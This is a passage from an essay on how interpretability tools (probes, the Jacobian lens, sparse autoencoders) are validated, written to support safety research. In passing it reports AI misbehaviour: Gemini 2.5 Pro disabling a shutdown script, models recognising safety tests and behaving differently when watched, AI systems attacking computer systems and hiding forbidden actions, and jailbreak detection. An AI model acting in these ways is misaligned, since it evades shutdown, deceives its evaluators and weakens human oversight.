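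Some of these probes detect more than wording. Garg retested probes by Marks and Tegmark against a baseline based on short sequences of letters and words. The baseline was right 97 to 99% of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a high probe score on those statements was weak evidence that the probe detected more than wording. But when a baseline trained on those statements was tested on Spanish–English translations, it was right only 49% of the time, while the published probes reached 97%.

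That result does not establish which property the probes detect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The training examples can also make two properties impossible to separate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe may be unable to distinguish truth from the answer the instructions call for if the model always follows its instructions in the training examples. In the picture network, "red" and "not blue" were inseparable for the same reason.

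Harding's third condition exposes another problem, which is that researchers usually label a probe's training statements by the facts. If a model has learned the myth that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a truth probe should classify that statement as false, but a belief probe should classify it as true. Training on factual labels therefore penalises a belief probe whenever it correctly detects one of the model's mistaken beliefs. Labels taken from the real board cause much less trouble for Othello-GPT because it rarely makes mistakes.

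The concept may also need splitting or redrawing, as "black" did. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth and finds that their directions overlap only partly. Probes trained on factual truth can fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But a single probe trained on all the domains performs well, so a probe's failure on a new domain does not show that the model lacks a general direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes also generalise much worse when judging a statement takes a few steps of computation.

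### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any activation, the lens returns a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later. Unlike a probe, it does not require the researcher to choose a property to test for.

To build the lens for a layer ℓ, researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h at one position would change the final layer's activation at that position and every later one. They average these effects over many positions in a thousand texts:

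J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own output weights W then translate that into scores for words:

scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here norm rescales the activation as the model normally does before choosing a word. The averaging is meant to separate the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce from its effect in one text.

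Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a page where people can try the tool, gives the example question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A person would think of a spider and then answer eight. If a model uses the same intermediate step, "spider" should rank highly at a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

A high rank would satisfy only the first of Harding's conditions. To test use, a researcher can swap the activation's components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" and check whether the answer changes from eight to six. Anthropic's team ran interventions of this kind. When they also suppressed the lens directions in general, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. To test misrepresentation, a researcher can look at wrong answers. If the model answers six without any edit, the lens should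 show an insect instead of a spider.

The team described the lens as imperfect. It covers only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. Two revisions followed within months. The R-lens changes how the calculation passes effects backwards through the layers. The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey adopts that change, sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate J for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. A final filter removes spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey preferred the new version because, across their tests, it more reliably showed the intermediate steps the model used in its reasoning.

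### When nobody knows the answer

A test with a known intermediate step is a sensible way to compare lenses, because it checks whether an explanation matches a network's intermediate stages as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a faithful explanation must match both.

The objection is that such tests cover only questions whose answers researchers already know and whose steps people can name. A lens that finds "spider" may still fail on reasoning that no person would follow. Wedgwood had the same difficulty when he extended his clay scale far beyond the range he had checked. Even in the known cases, researchers assume that the model represents a spider, when it might only have memorised that web-spinning animals have eight legs. Revising a lens until it shows the expected words could also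 make it worse at showing unexpected ones, if the filter removes a strange word that was correct.

Interventions can extend the checks somewhat. In Anthropic's safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test as artificial. When the team ablated the directions for those words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. The team could run this test without knowing the model's intermediate steps in advance. The result shows that the directions affected behaviour, but not that they represent exactly "fake".

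Outside reviewers have been positive but cautious. The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, judges the lens limited but useful, for example in generating hypotheses about a model's unusual behaviour. That use requires less of the lens because someone will test each hypothesis in another way.

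A lens that shows nothing unusual is harder to interpret. In 2022, a researcher who had used only linear probes for black and white could have reported that Othello-GPT had no accurate representation of the board. The model did have one, but under labels that nobody had yet tried. The lens has many more labels, but they are all single tokens, and a model may reason with concepts that have no word.

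## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: judging tools by the tasks they help with

Researchers can test an interpretability tool without first deciding what a feature is. They need a task with a known answer, such as picking out the harmful requests in a labelled set, and simpler methods to compare the tool with. This was the easy case for psychologists, as with the factory's block puzzle. Unlike Bridgman's rule, this approach leaves "feature" undefined and tests only whether the tool is useful.

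### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. New designs kept improving the usual scores, but it was unclear what a somewhat lower reconstruction error made possible in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported tests on a task that matters outside interpretability research. They tried to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful, even when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

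They expected SAEs to help probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents has fewer patterns available. If those latents matched the model's own concepts, the restricted probe should learn the important concepts rather than accidental patterns.

The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from the HarmBench dataset, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added four jailbreaks and some harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how many words a harmful request contains. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

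The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not separate the training prompts. About twenty latents together could, and they handled new prompts of the same kind. But they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

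Some of the relevant information was missing from the SAEs altogether. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAE. On familiar prompts, the difference was less than 0.003, so someone who checked only those would have thought the reconstruction was good enough.

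The linear probe was already almost perfect, so an SAE could hardly beat it on this test. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform the probe. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts inside the model, and an SAE may have equally good latents for accidental patterns and for real signs of harm.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made similar comparisons on a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE probes rarely won, and when they did, it was mostly because many of the training labels were wrong. The researchers also point out that earlier successes each came from a single detailed example, with comparisons of varying rigour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong simple method.

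Smith and colleagues say that their probing results alone would not have changed the team's plans. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with steering models and making them forget dangerous knowledge. The clear successes were mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a certain code pattern. So the team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for discovery.

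### What counts as a proxy task

In December 2025 the team applied the same reasoning to its whole programme. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They want each project to have a "North Star" (the real goal) and a proxy task (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal). They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. By that standard, lower reconstruction error is a poor proxy.

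A proxy task can be about understanding. In one of their examples, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it. A falsifiable prediction can also be a proxy task if it follows from an explanation of something that matters for the larger goal. The prediction that repeating the other name would confuse GPT-2 has the right form, though the DeepMind team would ask how the result helps with safety.

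The team warns that people can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every lie the model plans more carefully.

They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they had no reason to examine its activations.

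Their main example does involve activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method. The example shows that work on a model's internals can reveal a problem with a safety test. However, it is a weaker check on the tool than the harmful-request task, because nobody knows how often the model would misbehave if it believed a situation was real. Treating 8% as an estimate of that rate means assuming that the subtraction changed only the model's recognition of the test.

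### Anthropic's changed priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

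One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and companies want to know how training will affect a new model's behaviour.

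Anthropic had already used a task with a known answer to judge a new tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. The researchers then had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

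*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of this style of research, objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. The benchmark result does not rule this out, because an agent could follow up ten descriptions, discard nine false ones and still find the planted flaw. The result supports using the tool to generate leads, but not treating any single description as a record of what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own case studies with independent methods.

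### The case for tasks

A task provides a criterion from outside interpretability. Researchers who disagree about what a feature is can still agree that the linear probe detected harmful requests better than the SAE did. Potters similarly used Wedgwood's clay to compare furnaces, even though his Fahrenheit figures were badly wrong.

Testing tools on tasks also reveals weaknesses that internal scores miss. SAEs improved for years on measures that researchers had designed for them, yet a simple classifier still beat them at a task they should have been suited to. Smith and colleagues argue that if a technique were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where it beats simpler ones.

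Time also matters, because companies are already releasing AI agents and need whatever monitoring works now. Introducing an interview with Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead", because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

But judging a tool by a task moves some of the difficulty into the task's labels. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may be vague and depend on the values of whoever wrote the labelling rules. If two companies define it differently, the same probe could pass at one and fail at the other. Using a task is still an improvement, because people can read a disputed prompt and argue about it, which they cannot do with a direction in activation space.

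### The case for complete understanding

The older programme began with Chris Olah's attempt "to open the black box and understand all its pieces", as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes it. Its defenders care especially about future models. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering might help people anticipate those models' safety problems. A benchmark of known failures cannot directly test for problems that nobody has discovered yet.

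A tool tuned to today's tasks may also depend on details of today's models. The researcher Leo Gao defends the ambitious aim as a long-term bet that knowledge of the mechanism will carry over when the models change. Researchers who know why a probe works can check whether the reason still holds in a new model. If they know only its score, they have to collect new labelled examples, and they may have none for behaviour that nobody has seen.

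Cammarata's recent work somewhat supports this side. He trained versions of his improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible, with coarser categories in the smaller ones. If he is right, researchers could use what they learn about a small network to work out what to look for in a large one. However, he has shown this most thoroughly for image networks.

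In reply to the DeepMind statement, one reader argued that important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact. Newton and Darwin, the reader said, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true and disagrees internally about how much undirected research to support. It aims for a sign of progress within two weeks, or longer where experiments are slow, and it wants some researchers to continue with ambitious work.

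The team also replies that much existing interpretability research does not transfer well to new models, which is a fair answer to the claim that understanding transfers but benchmark success does not. In He and colleagues' comparison, even two training runs of the same small model relied on different numbers of heads, so a detailed account of one network may transfer less well than a simple recipe for training probes.

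### A right answer for the wrong reason

While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions.

Suppose 60% of the harmless prompts had a question mark and none of the harmful ones did. A probe that checked only for a missing question mark would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 60% of the time and tie the other 40%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8. If 60% of both kinds of prompt had a question mark, the same probe would score 0.5. The score of 0.8 would be reproducible, but it would not show whether the probe detected harm.

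The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. A linear probe would presumably have learned the same cues, so finding them with the SAE helped the team train a better probe. Smith and colleagues are not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

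Testing on unfamiliar prompts catches such a cue only if the new prompts separate it from harmfulness. If every available collection of harmful requests consisted of instructions, the probe would pass every test but fail when a user politely asked a dangerous question. Joshi and colleagues compare this limit to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Someone could look at them and weigh them any number of times without finding the difference that a magnet would reveal.

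Without rejecting the pragmatic approach, they object that researchers cannot tell from success on a proxy alone when to expect success elsewhere. For that, they want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which changes to the model they have tried and which other explanations remain.

### Evidence that would count against each side

The DeepMind team says it would return to SAEs if someone made substantial progress on their main flaws, and it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious reverse engineering that demonstrably worked on an important proxy task. These results would change its mind about particular tools, but stronger evidence against judging tools by the tasks they help with would be a series of tools that outperformed the alternatives on one generation of models and failed on the next, while tools based on a known mechanism kept working.

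The ambitious side is harder to refute because its aim has no deadline, so any failure can be attributed to unfinished work. In a fair test, researchers would take a mechanism they claim to understand in one model, predict how that model's successor will behave on unusual inputs, and compare their predictions with those of a probe trained on the earlier model's outputs. If their predictions were repeatedly no better than the probe's, there would be little reason to expect understanding of one model to carry over to the next.

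Much of the dispute is about goals, and no such result would settle that part. Lindsey's reasons concern urgent safety work and have little bearing on whether networks have true parts. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models and thinks they may come soon. Someone who expects them to come later, or to be built differently, could accept the results of every experiment described here and still choose to fund basic science.

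Validity matters again when people draw conclusions from a task. The scores show that the linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests in these datasets, but they do not establish that Gemma represents harmful intent along the probe's direction, or that a probe trained the same way will work on a future model. A pragmatist can do without the claim about representation but needs the one about future models, because the goals behind the proxy tasks mostly concern models that nobody has built yet.

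## What the cases have in common, and how current practice compares

A company that screens requests with a probe and a researcher who claims to know how GPT-2 picks a name need different evidence, but both can be misled in ways familiar to physicists, potters and psychologists. The cases suggest eight checks, all of which researchers can run before they agree on what a feature is, though they may still disagree about how much weight to give each result.

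| Check | Earlier case | Case in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is measured and what is inferred | The first thermoscopes tracked temperature, while their makers may have wanted felt warmth | A probe can read the board from an Othello model that does not reliably use it |
| Repeat the measurement | Regnault compared air thermometers filled to different densities | SAEs trained from different starting points share only some latents |
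| Compare tools that rest on different assumptions | Pouillet compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple | The weights of GPT-2's name movers support what ablation suggested |
| Run null controls | A standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people | Flexible maps matched an algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights |
| Intervene | Aitken removed the dust from steam, which could then cool without condensing | Editing Othello-GPT's board changed the moves it predicted |
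| Report rival explanations that also pass | One general ability or several interacting ones can produce the same test scores | The circuits in one small XOR network had 45,543 interpretations |
| Test outside the original range | Wedgwood compared clay with silver over four degrees and extended the line to 240 | SAE probes for harmful requests did worse on unfamiliar prompts |
| Say in advance what would revise the concept and what would reject the tool | Psychologists could save a failing anxiety test by splitting anxiety in two | When a linear probe for "black" and "white" failed, the labels were at fault |

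### Applying the checks

A network with fixed weights computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so repeating an identical measurement adds no information. To learn more from a repeat, a researcher has to vary something that should not affect the result, such as the random starting values of an SAE or the wording of the prompts. Regnault did this when he varied the glass of his thermometers.

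Tools with different assumptions can show that one word covers two properties. Researchers often guess what an attention head does from where it attends. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares attention patterns with the damage caused by ablating groups of heads at different stages of training. In two model architectures, ablating heads that later attended to the start of the text already caused damage about two billion training tokens before that pattern formed. At one checkpoint, ablating heads that attended sharply to the previous token caused no such damage. A researcher who looked only at attention would have misjudged how much both groups mattered.

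Interventions can also mislead. If many computations pass through one component, ablating it will damage all of them, even though the component may not perform any of them itself. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* calls such a component a bottleneck. To detect one, a researcher has to ablate the component and test tasks besides the one being studied.

How much rival explanations matter depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a researcher who only wants to sort texts into two classes can accept any description that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering requires the right subspace, but not necessarily the right directions within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. A researcher can therefore report which rival explanations remain and whether they would lead to different actions.

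The last check requires two predictions, because a failed test can count against either the concept or the tool. Suppose a researcher expects an SAE to have one latent for refusing requests. The researcher could decide beforehand to split "refusal" into three concepts if three latents each control refusals of a different kind of request. The researcher could also decide that the SAE has failed for this purpose if overwriting some activations reliably stops refusals but no latent or small group of latents corresponds to those activations. Without deciding this beforehand, the researcher can explain either result after seeing it.

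Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to recognise explanations that someone has patched to fit. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Take the latent that responded to "coffin" as well as "coffee". The label "coffee, and also coffins and coffers" might fit its activations as well as "words containing coff", but it is longer, so replacing it with the second label would raise the score. The formula needs an agreed measure of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list among the things the field has yet to define clearly.

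In at least one recent experiment, researchers set the criteria in advance. Researchers who patch a head, replacing its activation with one from another run, often assume that the measured effect would stay the same if other heads changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tests this on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit by changing an earlier S-inhibition head and measuring a name mover's effect again. The effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Before a replication on 24 new prompts, the researchers registered two criteria for the size of the change, and the results met both in all eight sentence templates. This supports one assumption behind the circuit, for one pair of head types.

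Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), proposes making this routine. A researcher would derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it blind on models not used to develop the explanation. The researcher would then intervene at several strengths and test on unfamiliar data.

### Where the cases differ

Interpretability researchers can run null controls and interventions far more easily than Regnault or Cronbach and Meehl could. They can copy a network, randomise its weights, change one activation and rerun the same sentence. Thermometer makers had no object without a temperature to use as a control, and psychologists could not raise the same child twice to test the effect of a single change.

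Researchers can also build networks with known contents. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests six published circuits for whether they preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. Circuits written into a model by hand came close to meeting these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The discovery methods may have picked the wrong components, or trained networks may not have such tidy circuits. The hand-built cases at least show that a good circuit can pass the tests.

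Interpretability is also harder because many of its tools share an assumption. Linear probes, SAEs, steering vectors and the Jacobian lens all treat a concept as a direction in activation space, or something close to it. If two tools each wrongly report a direction for a concept 20% of the time, both will be wrong about the same concept 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if every error comes from the shared assumption. In the second case, the second tool catches none of the first tool's errors. Pouillet's thermocouple was valuable because it did not depend on thermal expansion. The nearest equivalents in interpretability are tests that don't look for directions, such as reading an attention head's weights, ablating whole components, or predicting new errors in the model's output.

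Regnault also assumed that a thermometer's target has one value in each situation, so two disagreeing thermometers could not both be right. "Feature," however, may not name a single quantity. The neuron that promotes "John" has two functions if we count what activates it and one if we count what it adds, and both counts are correct. When interpretability tools disagree, researchers therefore have to consider that each tool may be measuring something real and that the mistake may be using the same name for different things. Regnault could set that possibility aside, but psychologists also face it with intelligence and depression.

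### An audit of causal claims

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how openly researchers state the assumptions behind their conclusions. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For example, a researcher who measures a circuit's importance by ablating it may assume that the ablation does not activate a dormant pathway. GPT-2's backup name movers violate that assumption. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. They still dispute each other's claims, but critics can see which assumptions to challenge.

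The first part of the audit covered ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods. Lin and Liu chose them deliberately rather than at random, and one coder searched the main texts. The second part covered 30 papers and used two coders, who saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and area of research. Cohen's kappa shows how far the two coders agreed beyond chance:

| What the coders looked for | 10 papers | 30 papers | Kappa |
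|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit causal claim in the abstract, with its basis | 0 (2 explicit without a basis, 8 implicit) | 18–22 implicit | 0.56 |
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 (6 discuss some assumptions) | 0 | 0.26 |
| A test that could refute the claim | 0 (3 have a partial one) | – | 0.52 |
| A validation score used in place of stated assumptions | 5 (3 more in part) | 19–26 | 0.43 |

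The last row covers what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, in which a paper reports that a circuit is faithful, or that a latent steers the model, and treats this as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. Of the 30 papers, 19 do this if we use the more lenient judgement where coders disagreed, and 26 if we use the harsher one. Under the lenient rule, all six SAE papers made the substitution, but only two of seven papers on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think published warnings about patching made its users more careful.

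They regard the absence of dedicated sections as their most robust finding, but the figure of 0 out of 30 is weak evidence for it because the coders worked from abstracts, which do not contain sections. The 0 out of 10 is better evidence because that coder searched the main texts, though it comes from one person and a small, hand-picked sample. The low kappa of 0.26 reflects disagreement about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partly disclosing an assumption. When another coder recoded the 30 records, agreement with the earlier settled codes on this question was only 0.08.

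The entry for the indirect-object circuit also seems too harsh. Lin and Liu refer to 10 heads where the circuit has 26, and they record no test that could refute the claim. But Wang and colleagues did test their assumptions, though not in a section named for them. They predicted that repeating the other name would cause GPT-2 to make errors, which could have turned out false. They also tested whether the circuit was complete and reported sets of heads for which the circuit failed the test.

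The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that formal disclosure is rare in well-known papers, but it cannot show how often researchers leave their assumptions untested. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, how the evidence supports it. In the main text, authors would number their assumptions and explain how each could fail and how that would affect the conclusion.

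### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues approach the problem through the wording of claims. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, in which each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below. (*What's your Use Case?* (2023) had already proposed dividing interpretability claims in a similar way.) For a model that refuses some requests, the rungs are:

| Rung | Question | Claim that a positive answer supports |
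|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would different activations have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this case |

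Doctors cannot treat and not treat the same patient, so they can never directly observe the answer to a question on the third rung. A researcher can get closer with a network by rerunning the same prompt with the activation changed. But it is hard to decide which change corresponds to the question. "What if the model had recognised this request as harmful?" does not specify which activation values to use, and the answer may depend on what the researcher holds fixed elsewhere in the network.

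Joshi and colleagues also place claims of necessity and uniqueness, such as "this is the circuit for refusal", on the third rung. These claims seem to require more than the result for a single prompt. Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations, as it did for the XOR networks, so researchers using the ladder still need to look for rival explanations.

A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them. A probe counted as observational and an ablation as interventional. Words such as "correlates with" put a claim on the first rung of the causal ladder, "causally affects" on the second, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" on the third. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) used wording that can suggest a higher rung than the method reached, and 23 of those were two rungs too high. The rate was almost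 the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch. The rate was highest for papers on circuit discovery, at 64% on average, and lowest for applied work, at 35%.

The share depends heavily on how literally we read the claims. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47%. Hedging did not change a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

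Language models did the coding. Seven of them agreed reasonably well about the methods, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement) of 0.66. For the wording of claims, alpha was 0.56, below the team's target of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced the original figure of 53.5%, but it gave 41.9% when the team reran it with a fixed prompt, which is below the 47 to 54% range they describe as robust. They stress that the study measures how readers could misunderstand claims and does not show that the underlying findings are wrong.

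### Two frameworks with five parts

The Mechanistic Validity website assesses the whole case for a circuit, not only the wording. Its page *The Five Validity Types* defines construct validity as whether the claimed entity is a coherent concept, and measurement validity as whether the instrument is trustworthy. Internal validity is whether the evidence shows that a component carries out the computation, and external validity is whether the result holds beyond the conditions tested. The site adds interpretive validity, which is whether the evidence supports the story told about the mechanism. It gives no overall score, because a circuit with strong causal evidence in one model and a circuit with moderate evidence in two models have different gaps.

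The site is unsigned, so its authority rests on its arguments alone. Its grades are not yet a usable standard because some of its pages conflict. *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the top grade, "validated", but the site's *Case Studies* page lists the algorithm for modular addition as "validated (within scope)". One page ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", and another seems to rank it above.

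Some individual requirements are more useful. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* asks researchers to name a measure, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence. They might say, for example, that a circuit claim fails if faithfulness on paraphrased prompts is below 0.5. In May 2026 the site knew of no circuit paper that had done this. It also proposes a measure of whether a circuit is specific to its task:

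selectivity = (faithfulness on the task − faithfulness on a related task) / faithfulness on the task

A circuit that scores 0.9 on indirect objects and 0.3 on subject-verb agreement has a selectivity of 0.67. A bottleneck would have a selectivity close to 0.

The site compares two discovery methods by dividing the number of components that both select by the number that at least one selects. If each method picks 12 heads and they share 8, the result is 8/16, or 0.5, which is the site's threshold for agreement. The site counts ablation and weight analysis as independent methods, but not two kinds of ablation. When it compared a weight-based method with an attribution method on subject–verb agreement, the overlap was about 0. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* treats such a disagreement as a finding, since it may mean that one method is flawed, that the two detect different properties,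 or that the target is underspecified.

Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* recommends defining the construct before choosing instruments, but thermometry developed in a different order. Nobody in 1600 could have written a definition of temperature that would last until 1854, and the instruments helped produce the later definition. Starting with a provisional definition fits that history better. The page's example about controls is more convincing. An interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48 may look good, but if random vectors score 0.44, the result covers only 0.04/0.56, or 7%, of the distance from random to perfect.

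Barez and colleagues propose a separate framework, also with five parts. Three cover whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of a behaviour the identified components explain, and whether the findings survive changes of random seed, settings and wording. The fourth is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific. The fifth is whether an explanation helps people. If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with it, the explanation's utility is 0.15. None of the eight checks covers this, so an explanation could pass them all and still be too complicated for anyone to use.

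They define specificity as the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the effect is 2 on the target and 0.5 on each of three controls, specificity is 2/3.5, or 0.57. With ten such controls, it falls to 2/7, or 0.29, for the same circuit, so specificity scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same controls.

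Barez and colleagues also object that researchers often report carefully selected examples, omit failures, and do not compare their method with random activations or single neurons. They say that persuasive explanations get more attention than evidence that the explanations are faithful. These criticisms match the cases in this field, though Barez and colleagues do not count how common each fault is.

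### Whether the checks would slow the field

Heavy requirements could discourage exploratory research, which needs room for rough ideas. Barez and colleagues admit that evaluating all five of their dimensions may take too many resources for large studies. Lin and Liu consider the objections that formal assumptions are premature in such a young field and that authors would fill the required sections with boilerplate. The first objection has some historical support, since Regnault would have made no progress if he had needed to justify every mercury thermometer in his apparatus before using it.

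The requirements apply to what researchers claim and leave them free to explore. A researcher can browse thousands of latents without controls and report an interesting one as a candidate. Lin and Liu's rules cover only papers that make causal claims. *Design Principles* treats "causally suggestive" findings as real results that researchers can publish without overstating them. Joshi and colleagues accept that findings with no guarantee of generalising may be enough for exploration, but not for deciding whether a system is safe to deploy.

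This reply is persuasive as long as reviewers and readers reward modest claims. If a paper about "the deception circuit" attracts more attention than one about "a set of heads that affects deception on these prompts", researchers who follow the rules will be at a disadvantage. The checks also differ widely in how much work they take. Comparing a circuit with random sets of the same size, or training a small SAE twice, takes little extra work. Listing every rival explanation is impossible in a large model, so researchers can only report how they searched and what they found.
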